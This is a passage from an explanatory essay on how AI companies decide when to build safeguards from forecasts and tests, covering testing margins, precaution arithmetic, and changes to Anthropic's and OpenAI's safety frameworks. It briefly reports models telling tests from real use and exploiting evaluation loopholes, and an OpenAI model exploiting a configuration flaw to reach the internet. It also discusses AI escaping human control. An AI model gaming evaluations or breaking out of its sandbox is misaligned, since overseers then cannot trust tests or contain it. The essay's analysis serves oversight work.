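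|---|---|---|
| None (continuous testing) | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 3 months | 13-fold | 4.4-fold |
| 6 months | 23-fold | 5.9-fold |

The margin should be even larger to allow for measurement error. The top of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than five times the central estimate, so a cautious company might multiply these margins by five.

Large margins can also make preparation seem premature. With six months between tests and a four-month doubling time, the company in the example would have to start building when its models could do tasks of about 3.5 hours, which is close to METR's estimate for GPT-5. Many people would find it strange to start then for a danger expected when models can do 80-hour tasks.

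Someone who distrusts extrapolation can't avoid it by relying on tests, because choosing a margin requires an assumption about growth. Having no margin means assuming that the capability won't grow while the company builds the safeguards. If the company tests continuously and chooses the 3.3-fold margin, but the capability doubles every four months, the margin runs out in under seven months and leaves five months without protection. If it chooses the eightfold margin and the capability doubles every seven months, the safeguards are ready nine months early. When the harm is severe, finishing nine months early is usually better than going five months without protection.

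### What a probability justifies

A forecast of danger also has to be weighed against the price of responding to it. Suppose a precaution costs 2 units and fully prevents a harm of 100. If the harm has a 5% chance of happening, its expected cost is 5 units and the precaution is worth taking. At a 1% chance the expected cost is only 1 unit, so the precaution costs more than it saves. The break-even point is

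p = cost of precaution / (harm × share of harm prevented)

which is 2% here. If the precaution prevents only half the harm, the break-even point rises to 4%, and the person who gives the danger a 5% chance has only a weak reason to pay.

The median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study put the risk at 0.12% and would refuse the 2-unit precaution, while the median concerned participant put it at 20% and would take it. Both would accept a 0.1-unit precaution that fully prevented the harm, because it breaks even at a risk of 0.1%. So people can agree on small precautions without settling their whole dispute about risk.

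This calculation compares acting now with never acting. Usually it is also possible to wait for a test. Suppose a free and perfectly accurate test will soon reveal whether the danger is real. If it is, the company pays for the precaution then, but there is a chance q that the harm arrives before the precaution is ready. The expected cost of waiting is

p × (2 + 100q)

When p is 5%, waiting has a lower expected loss than acting now as long as q is below 38%. The expected loss from acting now is 2 units. The expected loss from waiting is 0.6 units if q is 10% and 3.1 units if q is 60%.

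Two people can therefore agree that the danger has a 5% chance of being real, agree on every cost, and still reasonably disagree about whether to wait, because they differ about how much time a test would leave them. The speed of AI progress matters most to the decision here, since faster progress makes the harm more likely to arrive before the test is finished. Real tests are also slower and less conclusive than the one in the example. Vaccaro and colleagues note that large human trials can take months to plan, run and analyse, and the results of Active Site's eight-week laboratory trial were still consistent with a wide range of answers.

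### The burden of proof

When a test is inconclusive, the decision depends heavily on whether developers must show that a model is safe or critics must show that it is dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that studies of harmful uplift should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They want such studies to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern. Researchers who find no significant difference should also run an *equivalence test* before claiming safety. This checks whether the data rule out any effect larger than a limit chosen in advance.

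Active Site's trial shows that the result of an equivalence test can depend on the limit chosen. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, the interval for novices' success rate with AI ran from 0.74 to 2.62 times the rate without it. That would pass a test with a fivefold limit, the example Vaccaro and colleagues give, but fail one with a twofold limit. Even if developers bear the burden of proof, someone still has to decide how much uplift is acceptable.

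The quality of the tests also matters. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected. When a model doesn't show a dangerous capability in a test, that is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. But developers can't prove that nobody will ever find a harmful use for a model, so requiring such proof would block harmless systems along with dangerous ones.

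### How Anthropic's policy has changed

In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models. Most such efforts are voluntary. The frameworks generally pair safeguards with *capability thresholds*, levels of ability that would call for stronger protection.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was close to the rule in the first example when it began in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The policy's testing method included a sixfold buffer, which lasts about ten months for a quantity that doubles every four months.

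Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. It would now make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold, rather than run tests specified in advance. It also lengthened one of its testing intervals from three months to six, because frequent testing had left teams too little time to improve the tests. That reason is sensible, but longer intervals call for a larger margin, and Anthropic was giving up its numerical margin.

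The bigger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) had still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that they have contained the risk at each threshold, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard alone. Its reason is that if one careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace.

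Anthropic now commits to delaying highly capable models if it clearly leads its competitors, or if it has strong evidence that all of them have contained the risk and it has not yet matched them. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticism appears in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says the company abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. He is largely correct, because a promise to consider a pause is much weaker than a promise to pause.

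Anthropic's current policy relies on both tests and forecasts. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable models. Its threshold for automated AI research can be met if it observes *or expects* AI progress at double the earlier rate, automation plausibly caused much of the increase, and continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. In July, Anthropic clarified that the threshold isn't met if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, because progress might then continue at the same rate. Anthropic therefore can't tell from a current measurement alone whether a model meets the threshold.

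Anthropic has since said that it crossed this threshold, and Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cites a Financial Times report from November that the company had activated part of the policy. Once the threshold is crossed, the policy requires outside review of any Risk Report with significant redactions. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether the company's argument for safety is good enough, although Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to judge such arguments.

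Forecasts also guide what Anthropic builds in advance. In February 2026 it set a goal of being able, by January 2027, to find jailbreaks as effectively as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. It set this goal because it expected that future attackers might be more sophisticated than any it could then simulate. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished on 6 October, less than eight months after setting the goal. If it had waited for such an attacker to appear, it would still have had those months of work ahead of it.

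### Acting on "may" at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also relies on thresholds, and an early version listed forecasting among the safety team's duties, alongside evaluations and monitoring. After OpenAI updated the framework in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic's newer commitments likewise depend partly on what competitors do.

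In August 2026 OpenAI acted before its tests were conclusive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that preliminary evidence suggested its Astra model "may meet" the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Partly for that reason and partly because of the attack on Hugging Face, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. From 7 August it also required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that further tests supported the Critical designation, which the company announced on 1 September, 25 days after the monitoring requirement began.

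The early action turned out to be justified, though one case can't show how often such warnings are false alarms. In a rare estimate of what a precaution requires, OpenAI said monitoring needs roughly 20% as much computing as the model runs being monitored. It also said that securing its research systems had caused great cost and delay.

By August, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use, and another before outside release. The company has introduced *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It accepts that these requirements slow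 its releases.

Many of these changes followed incidents. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days in September, after one exploited a configuration flaw to get limited internet access. A company that waits for an incident gets much better evidence than a forecast provides, but it risks the first incident being a large one.

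### Resilience and its deadlines

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to transform the economy over decades, would prepare society for harm instead of restricting AI on the basis of a forecast. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they recommend making reducing uncertainty a major policy goal and resilience the main approach to catastrophic risks. They argue that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology. In slides for the essay, Narayanan summarizes the advice as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion" and says that preparation for catastrophic risks is on track, though work remains.

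The best argument for resilience is that it helps under many different forecasts. Faster repair of software flaws protects against human hackers as well as AI, and screening DNA orders guards against misuse no matter who places them. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an international list of priorities for safety research, includes both. The July 2026 edition made societal resilience a separate fourth area because growing numbers of incidents showed that prevention alone was not enough. It also reports that *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and modify, are an estimated 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. So even if a leading company strongly safeguards a dangerous capability, a model without reliable safeguards may offer it within a year.

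That lag is also how long defenders have to prepare once the leading model becomes dangerous. If they need 12 months and an open-weight model is only three months behind, they have to start nine months before the leading model reaches that point. Resilience therefore requires forecasts too, although a mistaken forecast does less harm when the preparations are useful anyway.

Resilience also seems less adequate if the danger is losing control of AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They propose shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits could rise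 as safety methods improved.

They suggest basing the limits on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. This would give regulators a number to watch. But InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Since reasoning probably caused much of the recent acceleration, a limit based mainly on perplexity could miss the progress it was meant to control.

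### Slowing down now

In his November essay, Amodei calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits. But he thinks the size of the risk depends on the choices developers and governments make, so slowing down is worthwhile if it gives them time to choose better.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. The company also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. If a capability doubles every four months, it grows by about 8% in 14 days and about 67% in 90. The 14-day wait gives staff time to examine a model before using it to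 develop the next one, but does little to slow the trend.

Anthropic says the six-week delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though the number doesn't show how serious they were. Those flaws already existed, so even someone who rejects every forecast about AI could think fixing them justified the delay.

Critics object to this policy for opposite reasons. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even the safety standards Anthropic aspires to "woefully inadequate". *AI is not normal technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI but says their policy conclusions may be right, because slowing down could weaken defences while adversaries improve their attacks. People who expect fast progress can therefore still disagree about whether to slow down.

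Supporters of pacing think their opponents underestimate the harm of running out of time. Their opponents think restrictions do far more damage than the delay itself, because they can hold back defensive tools and the benefits of AI. The two sides could agree about the danger and still disagree about these losses. Suppose a precaution would fully prevent a harm of 100 units. If the precaution causes a loss of 2 units, it is worth taking when the chance of the harm is above 2%, but if it causes a loss of 10, the chance must be above 10%. Two people who both give the harm a 5% chance will therefore make opposite decisions if they disagree about which figure is right.
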